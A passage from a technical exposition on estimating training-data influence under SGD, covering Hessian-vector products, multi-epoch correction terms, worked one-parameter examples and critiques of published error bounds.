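For instance, let $\ell=\theta_1^2\theta_2$, $\theta=(1,2)$ and $u=(1,3)$. The gradient is $(2\theta_1\theta_2,\ \theta_1^2)$ and its dot product with $u$ is $2\theta_1\theta_2+3\theta_1^2$. Differentiating that gives $(2\theta_2+6\theta_1,\ 2\theta_1)=(10,2)$. Forming the Hessian, which has rows $(4,2)$ and $(2,0)$ at this point, and multiplying it by $u$ gives the same result. In code, $u$ must be treated as a constant, even though the program computed it from model parameters.

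Automatic differentiation software can compute the product of the Hessian and $u$ in a few lines of code. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) describes an efficient method that first computes the slope of the loss in the direction $u$ and then takes the gradient of that slope. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a Hessian-vector product in reverse mode takes about 12 times as much computation as evaluating the function, regardless of the number of parameters. The program must, however, keep the intermediate results of the evaluation in memory.

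Steps 3 and 4 also share most of their computation. The dot products $u^\top\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)$ score the batch, and differentiating their average with respect to $\theta_t$ gives $H_tu$. *MAGIC* uses this by writing the dot product of $u$ with the updated parameters as one function. Its derivative with respect to the example weights gives the batch's scores with the sign reversed, and its derivative with respect to $\theta_t$ gives the next $u$.

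Hara and colleagues give the running time of the backward phase as order $TM\delta$, where $T$ is the number of steps, $M$ is the size of the largest batch and $\delta$ is the time to compute one gradient. Training has the same order, but the constant factor matters in practice. *MAGIC*, which also recomputes parameters it has not stored, takes three to five times as much computation as training for each test example. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this took 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

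The backward phase must be run again for every new query, so finding which training examples affected each of 500 test images takes 500 runs. Because the recursion is linear in $u$, one run can handle a weighted sum of queries, but it returns only the scores for that sum. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the individual scores from a smaller number of well-chosen sums. They judged the results by retraining without random 1% subsets of the data and computing the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss changes.

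Chen and colleagues used 500 test images and a network of 10 million parameters. All 500 backward runs gave a correlation of 0.91, while their best shortcut gave 0.45 with 100 runs and 0.34 with 50. On a language model of 92 million parameters, the corresponding correlations were 0.995, 0.55 and 0.39. The shortcut beat the alternatives they tried with the same amount of computation, but using a fifth of the runs cut the correlation roughly in half.

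### From a parameter change to a change in loss

The query vector $u$ makes the backward pass possible and determines what the scores mean. Hara and colleagues give several choices. For a classifier based on logistic regression, $u$ can be the gradient of the raw output whose sign decides the class. If the model puts an input in the negative class, a large positive score suggests that removing the training example could flip the prediction. If $u$ is the gradient of the loss on one test input, the scores estimate changes in that loss. In their experiments, $u$ is the average loss gradient over a whole validation set, so the scores from one backward pass estimate changes in the average validation loss.

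The quantity whose change is estimated needs a useful gradient, so the error rate is unsuitable because it jumps when single predictions change. When Hara and colleagues cleaned their image datasets, they ranked examples by estimated effect on validation loss and then checked whether the error rate fell.

All of these choices bring in another linearisation, separate from the one applied to the gradients at each update. A loss is a curved function of the final parameters, and the score treats it as flat:

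$$\ell(z_{\text{val}};\theta_{-j,T})-\ell(z_{\text{val}};\theta_T)\;\approx\;u^\top(\theta_{-j,T}-\theta_T).$$

So the score can be wrong even if the parameter change is exactly right. In the three-example run, let the validation loss be $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$. Its gradient at 1.25 is −1.75, and multiplying the three exact parameter changes by −1.75 gives these estimates:

| Example left out | Parameter change (exact) | Estimated change in validation loss | Actual change |
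|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.75 | +1.31 | +1.59 |
| B | +0.75 | −1.31 | −1.03 |
| C | −0.25 | +0.44 | +0.47 |

The estimates have the right signs and order, but their sizes are off by up to 27%. If the validation target is moved from 3 to 1, the estimate for leaving out A has the wrong sign. The gradient at 1.25 is then only 0.25, and the estimated change in loss is −0.19, an improvement. But the rerun without A passes the minimum at 1 and ends at 0.5, where the loss is 0.09 higher than before. The approximation is least reliable where the validation loss is nearly flat, and early stopping tends to pick a model close to such a point. The error is usually small anyway, because removing one example among thousands moves the parameters very little, and the error shrinks with the square of that movement.

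A forward pass avoids this error because it computes the estimated parameter change, whereas the backward pass computes only the dot product. One can then evaluate the loss directly at $\theta_T$ plus that change.

Hara and colleagues compare their estimate with $u^\top(\theta_{-j,T}-\theta_T)$, which uses the true parameter difference from a rerun but the same query vector $u$ as the estimate. Both quantities omit any curvature in the validation loss, so the comparison does not test the linearisation of that loss. Deng and colleagues compare their estimates with actual loss changes and split the error into parts. They trained a small digit classifier with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, and adapted the estimator to match. The great majority of the remaining error came from the estimated parameter change. The other errors, including those from rounding and the curvature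 of the validation loss, stayed small at all three learning rates they tried. The test covers one small network, with one example removed from one step at a time, but it suggests that repeatedly linearising the updates is the main source of error.

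## Examples seen in more than one epoch

When training makes several passes through the data, example $j$ comes up at steps $s_1<s_2<\dots<s_K$, once in each of $K$ epochs. Hara and colleagues apply the one-epoch estimator to each appearance and add the results:

$$\theta_{-j,T}-\theta_T\;\approx\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}Z_{T-1}Z_{T-2}\cdots Z_{s_k+1}\,\frac{\eta_{s_k}}{|S_{s_k}|}\,\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_{s_k}).$$

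The backward algorithm already computes this sum, because it adds to an example's score at every step that uses the example. Each term passes through all later updates, including those that use example $j$ again. The propagation matrices of those updates contain example $j$'s Hessian, although the counterfactual run never uses example $j$.

### What the sum computes exactly

The down-weighting argument for one epoch extends to several if example $j$ gets the weight $1-\varepsilon$ at every appearance. Let $a_t$ be 1 if batch $t$ contains the example and 0 otherwise. The update is then

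$$\theta_{t+1}(\varepsilon)=\theta_t(\varepsilon)-\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\Big[\sum_{i\in S_t}\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t(\varepsilon))-\varepsilon\,a_t\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_t(\varepsilon))\Big].$$

Write $\dot\theta_t$ for the derivative of $\theta_t(\varepsilon)$ with respect to $\varepsilon$, and $H_{j,t}$ for the Hessian of example $j$'s loss at step $t$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\dot\theta_{t+1}=\Big(Z_t+\varepsilon\,a_t\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}H_{j,t}\Big)\dot\theta_t+a_t\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_t).$$

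At $\varepsilon=0$, the term with $H_{j,t}$ disappears. The remaining recursion multiplies the existing derivative by $Z_t$ and adds a new gradient term each time the example appears. Expanding this recursion gives Hara and colleagues' sum, which is therefore the exact derivative of the final parameters at $\varepsilon=0$ for twice-differentiable losses and any number of epochs. As with one epoch, the error comes from using that derivative to extrapolate to $\varepsilon=1$. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) makes the same extrapolation.

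### The correction for full removal

To estimate full removal more closely, go back to the difference $d_t=\theta_{-j,t}-\theta_t$ and look at an update whose batch contains example $j$. The original run uses the whole batch and the counterfactual run uses everything except $j$, so

$$d_{t+1}=d_t-\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t\setminus\{j\}}\Big[\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t+d_t)-\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)\Big]+\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_t).$$

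This is exact. Applying the Taylor approximation to each bracket brings in the Hessians of the other examples in the batch, but not that of $j$. Since $Z_t$ subtracts the Hessians of the whole batch, $j$'s share has to go back in:

$$d_{t+1}\approx\Big(Z_t+\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}H_{j,t}\Big)d_t+\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_t).$$

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, use this recursion whenever the example reappears and the ordinary one with $Z_t$ at all other steps. They call the result ACC-SGD-IE, for accumulative SGD-influence estimator. At the example's first appearance $d_t$ is zero, so the extra term is also zero and the two estimators agree over a single epoch.

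If example $j$'s loss curves upward, its gradient tends to pull the parameters back after they move. The sum includes this pull each time the example reappears, but the counterfactual run doesn't, because it never uses the example. The sum therefore tends to underestimate the effect of removal.

The older estimator's sum carries the effect of an early removal through all later epochs, so Shi and colleagues' description of it as treating the epochs as independent is a little misleading. The sum leaves out the interaction between removals. Removing the example from the second epoch has a different effect once it is missing from the first.

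### Two epochs by hand

A model with a single parameter $\theta$ trains on two examples in the order A, B, A, B. Example A has loss $\tfrac12(\theta-4)^2$ and example B has loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$. The parameter starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and each batch holds one example. Each update on A moves $\theta$ halfway to 4, and each update on B moves it halfway to 0. Without A, $\theta$ stays at 0.

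| After update | Original run | True difference without A | Sum over appearances | Corrected recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| B | 1.25 | −1.25 | −1 | −1.25 |

The columns first differ at the second A. The original run's parameter is 1 at that step and A's gradient is −3, so leaving A out contributes $0.5\times(-3)=-1.5$. The sum also multiplies the existing difference of −1 by the propagation matrix, which is 0.5 because A's Hessian is 1, giving a total of −2. The corrected recursion adds $0.5\times1$ back to the matrix, which keeps the whole −1 and gives −2.5.

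With the weight $1-\varepsilon$ on A, the final parameter is $1.25-\varepsilon-0.25\,\varepsilon^2$. Its slope at $\varepsilon=0$ is −1, which matches the sum. If A's weight falls by 1%, the sum predicts a change of −0.01 and the true change is −0.010025. If A is removed entirely, the quadratic term adds another −0.25, so the true change is −1.25 and the sum misses a fifth of it. The error arises because the second use of A multiplies the weight by a gradient that already depends on the weight. Changing curvature does not contribute, since both losses are quadratic.

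The gap in this example grows with more epochs. It is 0 after one epoch, 0.25 after two and 0.375 after three, and it approaches 0.44 as the true change approaches −1.33. The example is extreme because A is half of the dataset and fills its whole batch. In a batch of 64, the missing Hessian is one of the 64 averaged and affects only one step per epoch.

### The same gap at a minimum

Suppose every batch contains the entire training set and training continues until nothing moves. Setting $d_{t+1}=d_t$ in each recursion gives its final value. With $H$ for the average Hessian and $H_j$ for example $j$'s Hessian at the minimum, the two limits are

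$$\frac1N H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_j;\hat\theta)\quad\text{(sum)},\qquad \frac1N\Big(H-\frac1N H_j\Big)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_j;\hat\theta)\quad\text{(corrected)}.$$

The first is the influence function. The second is one step of Newton's method on the remaining data, starting from the full-data minimum. In the earlier example of estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the influence function predicted that removing the 10 would change the estimate by −1.5. The Newton step predicts $-6/3=-2$, which is correct. In linear regression, the Newton step also includes the division by $1-v_i$ that the influence function lacks.

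The Newton step is exact only for quadratic losses. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) derives the size of the errors for logistic regression with $n$ examples and $d$ normally distributed input features, where $d$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. When one randomly chosen example is removed, the average error of the Newton step is of order $d/n^2$, and the average distance between the Newton step and the influence function is of order $d^{3/2}/n^2$, both up to logarithmic factors. The Newton step is therefore closer to retraining than the influence function is, by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$.

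Both errors shrink as $1/n^2$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Putting the missing Hessian back removes one of them, but the estimate's order of accuracy in $n$ stays the same. How much the correction helps depends on which error is larger. In this model, the missing Hessian matters more when there are many features. For neural networks, experiments are needed to find out how much the correction helps.

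### What the correction costs

The backward pass takes little compute because it uses the same vector $u$ for every training example. With the correction, the matrix at an update depends on which example is missing, so each example needs its own vector. For $n$ training examples, Shi and colleagues count about $n$ Hessian-vector products per update, compared with one for the sum. In an experiment the size of Hara and colleagues' image experiment, with 12,500 updates and 40,000 photographs, that means about 500 million products instead of 12,500.

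There is little reason to estimate influence when the estimate takes this much computation. Running the counterfactual for every example would give exact results and probably take less computation, since it requires $n$ batch gradients per update, and a batch gradient takes no more computation than a batch Hessian-vector product.

Shi and colleagues list several ways to reduce the computation: restricting the calculation to the most relevant layers, such as the last one; storing only some intermediate models and interpolating the others; applying the correction at random half of the time; or using it only in the early epochs. They acknowledge that the computation still grows with the size of the dataset. For now, the correction is more useful as a diagnostic than as a practical tool, because it shows how much of the sum's error comes from the missing Hessian.

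### How much it helps in practice

Shi and colleagues took three two-class problems that Hara and colleagues had used: the Adult census data, messages from two newsgroups about computer hardware, and handwritten ones and sevens from MNIST. In each of 20 runs with different seeds, they drew 400 training and 400 validation examples, retrained without each training example, and compared the true changes in validation loss with the estimates. They did this with a two-layer neural network and with logistic regression, whose loss is convex. The results on clean data, with the sum first and the corrected recursion second, were:

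| Model and data | Kendall's tau | Jaccard index, top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Network, Adult | 0.41 → 0.42 | 0.36 → 0.38 |
| Network, newsgroups | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.14 → 0.16 |
| Network, MNIST | 0.40 → 0.41 | 0.41 → 0.43 |
| Logistic regression, Adult | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.94 → 0.94 |
| Logistic regression, newsgroups | 0.91 → 0.97 | 0.69 → 0.94 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.91 → 0.96 |

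For the network, tau rose by 0.02 on average. Its standard deviation between seeds was much larger, at 0.13 to 0.16, but a small gain can still be consistent across seeds if both estimators are applied to the same runs. The root-mean-square error of the estimates fell by 2% on the newsgroups, 8% on Adult and 41% on MNIST.

With logistic regression, the ranking was already good before the correction, which removed most of the remaining error on the newsgroups. The network's tau stays near 0.4 or below even after the correction, so the missing Hessian explains only a small part of the disagreement there.

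Shi and colleagues repeated the tests with corrupted data. With noise added to the input features, the correction raised the network's average tau over five settings from 0.18 to 0.22. The average relative increase was 38%, in large part because tau rose from 0.05 to 0.11 in one newsgroup setting, which is still close to no agreement. With 10% or 30% of the labels flipped, the network's average tau rose from 0.34 to 0.35. For logistic regression, tau fell by about 0.01 in two of the five feature-noise settings.

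The evidence for the correction is stronger in long runs. Shi and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the newsgroups for 40 epochs, with ten seeds and several batch sizes and learning rates, and compared the estimators during training. In the settings they highlighted, which were the most favourable, the corrected recursion's error for logistic regression was 1% below the sum's at epoch 2 and 86% below it at epoch 38. Its Jaccard index for the top 10% stayed above 0.6, while the sum's fell to 0.4.

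For the network, both estimators' errors grew with training, but the corrected estimator's error grew more slowly. The sum's Jaccard index fell from 0.82 to below 0.7, while the corrected estimator's stayed above 0.8. Across all the network settings, the correction lowered the error at epoch 38 by 32% to 46%. One would expect this pattern from a term that acts once per epoch. However, a network on the same newsgroups had scored only 0.14 and 0.16 on the same index in the first experiment, so the training setup evidently affects accuracy much more than the choice between these two estimators.

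Shi and colleagues also add the correction to data value embeddings and use it to select examples for data cleansing.

### Does the error shrink geometrically?

Shi and colleagues also present a theorem for strongly convex losses, whose curvature is at least some positive $\lambda$ in every direction. According to the theorem, the corrected estimator's error falls at least as fast as $(1-\tfrac12\eta\lambda)^m$, where $m$ counts the updates since the run first used the example. Their bound for the sum falls only as $1/m$. If the theorem held, longer training would make the corrected estimate almost perfect.

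It can hold only if new errors stop entering. Let $\tilde d_t$ be the corrected estimate and $e_t=d_t-\tilde d_t$ its error. Subtracting the corrected recursion from the exact one gives

$$e_{t+1}=V_te_t-\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t\setminus\{j\}}\rho_{i,t},$$

where $V_t$ is the corrected propagation matrix and $\rho_{i,t}$ is what the Taylor approximation leaves out of example $i$'s gradient change. Strong convexity makes $V_t$ shrink the old error. But each update also adds new remainders, whose size depends on the square of the true difference $d_t$. When an example is missing from every epoch, $d_t$ generally settles at a value other than zero, and the remainders keep coming unless the losses are quadratic.

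Hara and colleagues' proof for non-convex losses bounds each step's remainder by the squared difference between the runs. Deng and colleagues derive the same structure for AdamW and note that the part caused by the loss's changing curvature also appears with non-adaptive optimisers. Shi and colleagues instead bound the remainder by the square of the estimator's error. This step would be valid if the error equalled the true difference between the runs, which happens only when the estimate is zero. In their lemma for the non-convex case, they write the error as $\theta_{-j,t}-\theta_t$, which is the true difference.

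A small counterexample shows that the theorem fails as stated. Train one parameter on eight examples, all in every batch, with a learning rate of 0.4 and a start at 0. Seven examples have the gradient $\theta+\theta^2/4$ and the eighth has the gradient $\theta-9.75$. Between 0 and 1, where both runs stay, the curvatures lie between 1 and 1.5 and the theorem's conditions hold. (They have to refer to a limited region, because no strongly convex loss has bounded gradients everywhere.)

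The original run converges to 1. Without the eighth example, the parameter stays at 0, so the true change approaches −1. The corrected recursion settles at $-8.75/10.5=-0.83$ and the sum at $-8.75/11.5=-0.76$. The corrected recursion is closer to the true change, but its error grows from zero after the first update to 0.17. After 100 updates, the theorem's bound is about one ten-billionth.

Repeating the argument with the true difference in the remainder gives a weaker bound that does hold. If the learning rate is at most the reciprocal of the largest curvature, and the Hessians change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the error never exceeds $LD^2/(2\lambda)$, where $D$ is the largest distance between the two runs' parameters at any step. The bound is 0.25 in the counterexample. The error stays small when one example moves the parameters little, but more training does not necessarily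 reduce it.

The 40-epoch experiments fit this better than they fit the theorem. For logistic regression with batches of 400, the error fell during training at learning rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, but rose at 0.01. Shi and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the higher-order Taylor remainder, which their proof treats as vanishing.

Their theorem for non-convex losses has a similar weakness. They bound both errors by expressions that grow exponentially with the square root of the number of updates, divide one bound by the other, and conclude that the corrected estimator's relative advantage grows without limit. But the ratio of two upper bounds does not determine the ratio of the errors. The proof also makes the same substitution of error for difference, and its last line multiplies the sum's bound by the number of updates, which the preceding line does not require. Without that factor,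 one part of the ratio no longer shrinks as training continues.

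## When the linear approximation fails

Neural-network losses are not quadratic, so the accuracy of an SGD-influence estimate depends on how much the curvature changes between the original and counterfactual runs.

### What the estimator assumes

Suppose the counterfactual run omits example $j$ at step $s$, its only appearance. From then on, the true difference between the runs follows an exact recursion that looks almost like the estimator's:

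$$d_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t\bar H_t)\,d_t.$$

Here $\bar H_t$ is the batch Hessian averaged along the straight line between the two runs' parameters. The estimator replaces it with $H_t$, the batch Hessian at the original run's parameters.

The linear approximation requires a twice-differentiable loss, as Hara and colleagues state. It also requires the curvature on the original path to be close to the average curvature between the two paths, so the parameter difference usually must be small. If the curvature is constant, the approximation holds even when the difference is large, but an abrupt change in curvature can cause a large error even when the difference is tiny.

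The network in Hara and colleagues' accuracy test violates the differentiability assumption because it uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and the Hessian on either side does not reflect the jump.

With the loss $\tfrac12(\max(0,\theta)-1)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, suppose the original run is at $\theta = 0.01$ and the counterfactual run is at $\theta = -0.01$. The original run has a gradient of −0.99 and moves to 0.109, while the counterfactual run has a gradient of zero and stays where it is. The difference grows from −0.02 to −0.119, but the linear rule gives −0.018. A smaller parameter difference makes a kink between the two runs less likely, but doesn't shrink the jump in the gradient at the kink.

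### How the errors build up

The linear approximation can also be inaccurate for smooth losses. The loss $\theta^4/4$ has gradient $\theta^3$ and curvature $3\theta^2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update moves the original run from $\theta=1$ to 0.9, and the linear rule multiplies any difference from that run by $1-0.1\times3=0.7$. The table compares the rule with actual updates for two starting differences, after one update and after five.

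| Starting difference | Updates | True difference | Linear estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 | −0.0729 | −0.07 | 4% |
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.4125 | −0.35 | 15% |
| −0.1 | 5 | −0.0324 | −0.0292 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 5 | −0.241 | −0.146 | 40% |

For the larger difference, the curvature averages 1.75 between 0.5 and 1, but the estimator uses its value at 1, which is 3, and so shrinks the difference too much. The absolute error after one update is about 22 times as large as for the smaller difference, close to the factor of 25 expected from an error proportional to the square of the difference.

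With $e_t$ for the true difference minus the estimate, subtracting one recursion from the other gives

$$e_{t+1}=Z_te_t+\eta_t(H_t-\bar H_t)\,d_t.$$

Every update adds a new error and multiplies the old one by the propagation matrix. Old errors therefore shrink in directions where the batch curvature is between 0 and $2/\eta_t$, and grow where it is negative or above $2/\eta_t$. At a learning rate of 0.05, the upper limit is 40. In a direction with curvature 50, each update multiplies the old error by −1.5, so after ten updates it is about 58 times as large.

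Negative curvature can send the runs with and without the example to different minima. The loss $(\theta^2-1)^2/4$ has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. If the original run is at 0.01 and the run without the example is at −0.01, and both continue with the same small learning rate, they end at 1 and −1, a true difference of −2. The estimated difference grows from −0.02 to about −0.77 as the original run moves away from 0, then shrinks towards zero as the run approaches 1, where the curvature is positive. The final estimate therefore wrongly suggests that removing the example hardly matters.

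Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), argue that this divergence limits any influence estimate based on a first-order expansion. They derive the same kind of recursion for a small change in the training loss. Their bound on the distance between the two runs grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. They call the bound quite pessimistic, but in their experiments the derivative of the parameters still grew faster than linearly with the number of steps, and predictions became less accurate as training continued. They conclude that influence estimates can predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps, but not of retraining in general.

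### A convex bound that does not beat zero

Hara and colleagues prove two bounds on the error of the one-epoch estimator. Theorem 5 covers losses whose curvature lies between two positive numbers, $\lambda$ and $\Lambda$, in every direction, with learning rates of at most $1/\Lambda$. Define

$$h_j(a)=\frac{\eta_s}{|S_s|}\,\|\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_s)\|\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(1-\eta_ta),$$

which is the length of the initial difference after later updates have shrunk it at a steady curvature of $a$. The theorem's bound is

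$$\|(\theta_{-j,T}-\theta_T)-\Delta\theta_{-j}\|\le\sqrt{2\big(h_j(\lambda)^2+h_j(\Lambda)^2\big)},$$

where $\Delta\theta_{-j}$ is the estimate. The preprint, which includes the proofs, and Hara and colleagues' conference version print the same formula.

A lemma in the preprint shows that, under the same assumptions, the true parameter difference is never longer than $h_j(\lambda)$. Always estimating zero would therefore give an error of at most $h_j(\lambda)$, whereas the theorem's bound is always more than $\sqrt2$ times that. For example, if the initial difference has length 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature lies between 1 and 2, then after ten updates Theorem 5 bounds the error by 0.52, while an estimate of zero is off by at most 0.35. The estimator may be much more accurate than its bound, as it is for quadratic losses, but the theorem does not show that its estimate is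 more informative than zero.

The plus sign is also suspicious. If $\lambda$ and $\Lambda$ are nearly equal, the curvature is nearly constant and the estimate is nearly exact, yet the bound is close to its largest value, $2h_j(\lambda)$. With one parameter, the argument in the proof supports a minus sign, which would make the bound close to zero when $\lambda$ and $\Lambda$ are nearly equal.

With several parameters, even the printed bound can fail. Suppose each later batch loss is nearly flat in one direction and has curvature close to $1/\eta$ in the perpendicular direction, and that the flat direction at points on the original path differs from the one at points between the two paths. One update can then turn the estimate by 22.5 degrees and the true difference by 22.5 degrees the other way, shortening each by only about 8%. After four updates, they point in opposite directions and are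 1.46 times their initial length apart, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 1.41. The lemma alone supports only a bound of $2h_j(\lambda)$.

A stronger assumption gives a more useful result. Suppose the Hessians also change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, which Hara and colleagues assume only for non-convex losses. Let $D$ be the length of the initial difference, $n$ the number of later updates and $\eta$ a constant learning rate. Each update then adds an error of at most $\tfrac12\eta L$ times the squared difference, while convexity shrinks both the difference and the old errors. Summing gives

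$$\|e_T\|\le\frac{LD^2}{2\lambda}(1-\eta\lambda)^{n-1}.$$

This error bound is smaller than the bound for estimating zero influence, $D(1-\eta\lambda)^n$, if $LD<2\lambda(1-\eta\lambda)$. Since $D$ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, a smaller learning rate or a larger batch makes the condition easier to meet.

### Bounds without convexity

Theorem 6 drops convexity. It assumes that gradients are no longer than $G$, that curvature is at most $\Lambda$ (the proof also needs it to be at least $-\Lambda$), and that the Hessians change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The learning rate is constant within a run and proportional to $\gamma/\sqrt T$, so longer runs take smaller steps. The error is then at most

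$$\frac{e^{O(\gamma\Lambda\sqrt T)}\,\gamma^2\,T\,G^2L}{\Lambda}.$$

The exponential comes from the worst case for the propagation matrices. In a direction with curvature $-\Lambda$, an update multiplies an existing error by $1+\eta\Lambda$. Over $T$ such updates, the total factor is about $e^{\eta\Lambda T}$, or $e^{\gamma\Lambda\sqrt T}$ at this learning rate. With $\gamma\Lambda=1$, that is about 22,000 for $T=100$ and $10^{43}$ for $T=10{,}000$. In real training, an error would rarely stay in the direction of the most negative curvature throughout, so the bound is a poor estimate of typical errors.

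The proof also loosely bounds the distance between the runs by $2\eta GT$, which is how far apart they would end up if they took full-length steps in opposite directions throughout. But the runs first differ by only one example's gradient, divided by the batch size. For 12,500 updates and batches of 64, the proof's distance is at least 1.6 million times this initial difference, and the bound contains the square of that distance. Starting from the actual initial difference would restore the batch size to the bound, but the difference can also grow exponentially, which would double the exponent.

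One reviewer of Hara and colleagues' paper considered Theorem 5 unimportant because the convex case was already understood, and saw Theorem 6 as provable but unnecessary. Another pointed out that the non-convex bound becomes loose as $T$ grows and asked how accuracy changed during training. The NeurIPS summary of the reviews was more favorable and called the theory solid. Hara and colleagues replied to the reviewers that the error can grow with the number of steps, as they had seen in a preliminary experiment, and that this was why their estimates were less accurate for neural networks than for logistic regression.

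Wang and colleagues call Hara and colleagues' bound very loose and prove one that does not grow with the number of steps. They keep the conditions on gradients and changing Hessians, and add two others. The learning rate must follow $\eta_t=C/\sqrt{Tt}$ for some constant $C$, and the size of the Hessians must fall at least as fast as $\Lambda/\sqrt t$. The error is then at most

$$\tfrac{32}{3}\,G^2C^3L\,e^{C\Lambda}.$$

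The learning-rate schedule keeps $T$ out of this bound. With $C=1$ and 10,000 updates, the learning rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the learning rates add up to just under 2. Their sum never exceeds $2C$, however long the run, so longer training doesn't let the parameters move further. The bound stays independent of $T$ even if the Hessians don't shrink, as long as their size stays below $\Lambda$, because the exponential factor is then $e^{2C\Lambda}$. A schedule that decays as $1/\sqrt t$ from a fixed peak doesn't keep $T$ out of the bound, because its learning rates add up to about $2\sqrt T$ times the peak.

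In long runs, this bound is also larger than the error from estimating zero influence. If the Hessian condition holds between the two runs as well as on the original path, leaving out one use of an example changes the final parameters by at most $CGe^{C\Lambda}/\sqrt T$. The error from estimating zero therefore approaches zero as $T$ grows, while Wang and colleagues' bound stays the same. The weakness is in the proof, which again allows the runs to separate at the maximum rate.

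With the smaller difference, the same argument gives an error of at most $G^2C^3Le^{3C\Lambda}/T$, which falls faster than the bound on the influence itself as $T$ grows. So the conditions support the estimator, but only for a schedule under which each example's influence on the final parameters becomes very small.

### Measuring the error

Since the bounds are so loose, measurements are a better guide to the size of the error. Deng and colleagues, writing in May 2026, sort its sources into three levels:

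- Config-level error arises when the formula does not match the actual training procedure, for example because it assumes a different optimiser.
- Algorithm-level error comes from approximations in the calculation, such as the first-order Taylor approximation.
- System-level error comes from rounding and from graphics processors that do not give identical results each time. It also affects the reruns that serve as the ground truth.

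One test of the Taylor approximation used a small fully connected network and a small convolutional network, each trained for one epoch on 4,992 handwritten digits in 78 batches of 64. The optimizer was again AdamW, with a matching estimator. At each of three learning rates from 0.001 to 0.00001, the test compared the estimated parameter change with the true change from leaving out one example at one step and retraining. The error was larger at higher learning rates throughout the run, and it also increased with the number of remaining steps. Near the end of training, the estimates ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates.

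The error recursion accounts for both effects. In a short SGD run, the initial difference is proportional to the learning rate, and each later update adds an error proportional to the learning rate times the squared difference. Over the same number of updates, a learning rate ten times as high should therefore give roughly a thousand times the absolute error and a hundred times the relative error. When an example is used later in the run, fewer updates remain to add error. No updates follow the last batch, so the estimated parameter change for an example in that batch is exact under SGD.

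Deng and colleagues also trained the two networks with plain SGD and computed Spearman correlations between the estimated and true changes in validation loss:

| Learning rate | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 0.0001 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 0.000001 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

The fully connected network's correlation rises as the learning rate falls, as expected. The convolutional network's correlation drops again at learning rates below 0.001, which the Taylor approximation alone can't explain. The calculation also replaces the Hessian with products of gradients, and the experiment doesn't separate the error this introduces from the others. The highest correlations are the least interesting, because 78 updates at a learning rate of 0.00001 barely train a network. Lowering the learning rate to get better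 estimates also produces a different model, unless training runs longer to compensate.

### Predicting which estimates are wrong

Deng and colleagues derive a proxy for each example's error that requires no retraining. For parameter $i$, the error that AdamW's update at step $t$ adds is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\eta_t\,\|\delta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{v_i}}+\frac{\eta_t\,(H_t\delta_t)_i^2}{v_i},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the estimated parameter difference and $v_i$ is AdamW's running average of that parameter's squared gradients. The first term reflects changing curvature, and the second comes from AdamW's rescaling of each parameter's step.

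The full derivation carries each step's error through the later updates before summing the errors. Deng and colleagues tested a simpler version that sums the errors directly, assuming that later updates change them little. Across all 4,992 examples, the Spearman correlation between this proxy and the length of the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89 for both networks at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001.

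That is a strong result for a formula that needs no reruns, but two other factors may explain part of the correlation. The test pools examples from the whole run, and those used early tend to have larger errors because more updates follow. Examples with a large influence also tend to have large absolute errors. The correlation therefore does not establish that the proxy can find estimates with large errors relative to their size, which matter most when deciding whether to trust a ranking. Correlations within single batches, using relative errors, would be a better test.

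Computing the proxy also requires the estimated difference at every later step, not just at the end. Deng and colleagues report that this adds one Hessian-vector product per step for a single example. Computing the proxy for the whole dataset requires carrying a separate vector forwards for each example.

### How far ahead to look when choosing data

The error's growth matters when a program uses influence estimates to choose training data during the run. Deng and colleagues score each candidate by its estimated effect on the validation loss $K$ steps later. A larger $K$ captures more of the candidate's later effects but also accumulates more approximation error.

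They tested this trade-off by training the fully connected network with AdamW for 20 epochs. At each step, the program drew 64 candidates and trained on the 32 with the best scores. Of the four values of $K$ that they tried, the one with the lowest test error increased as the learning rate fell:

| Learning rate | Best look-ahead among 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 10 |
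| 0.0001 | 25 |

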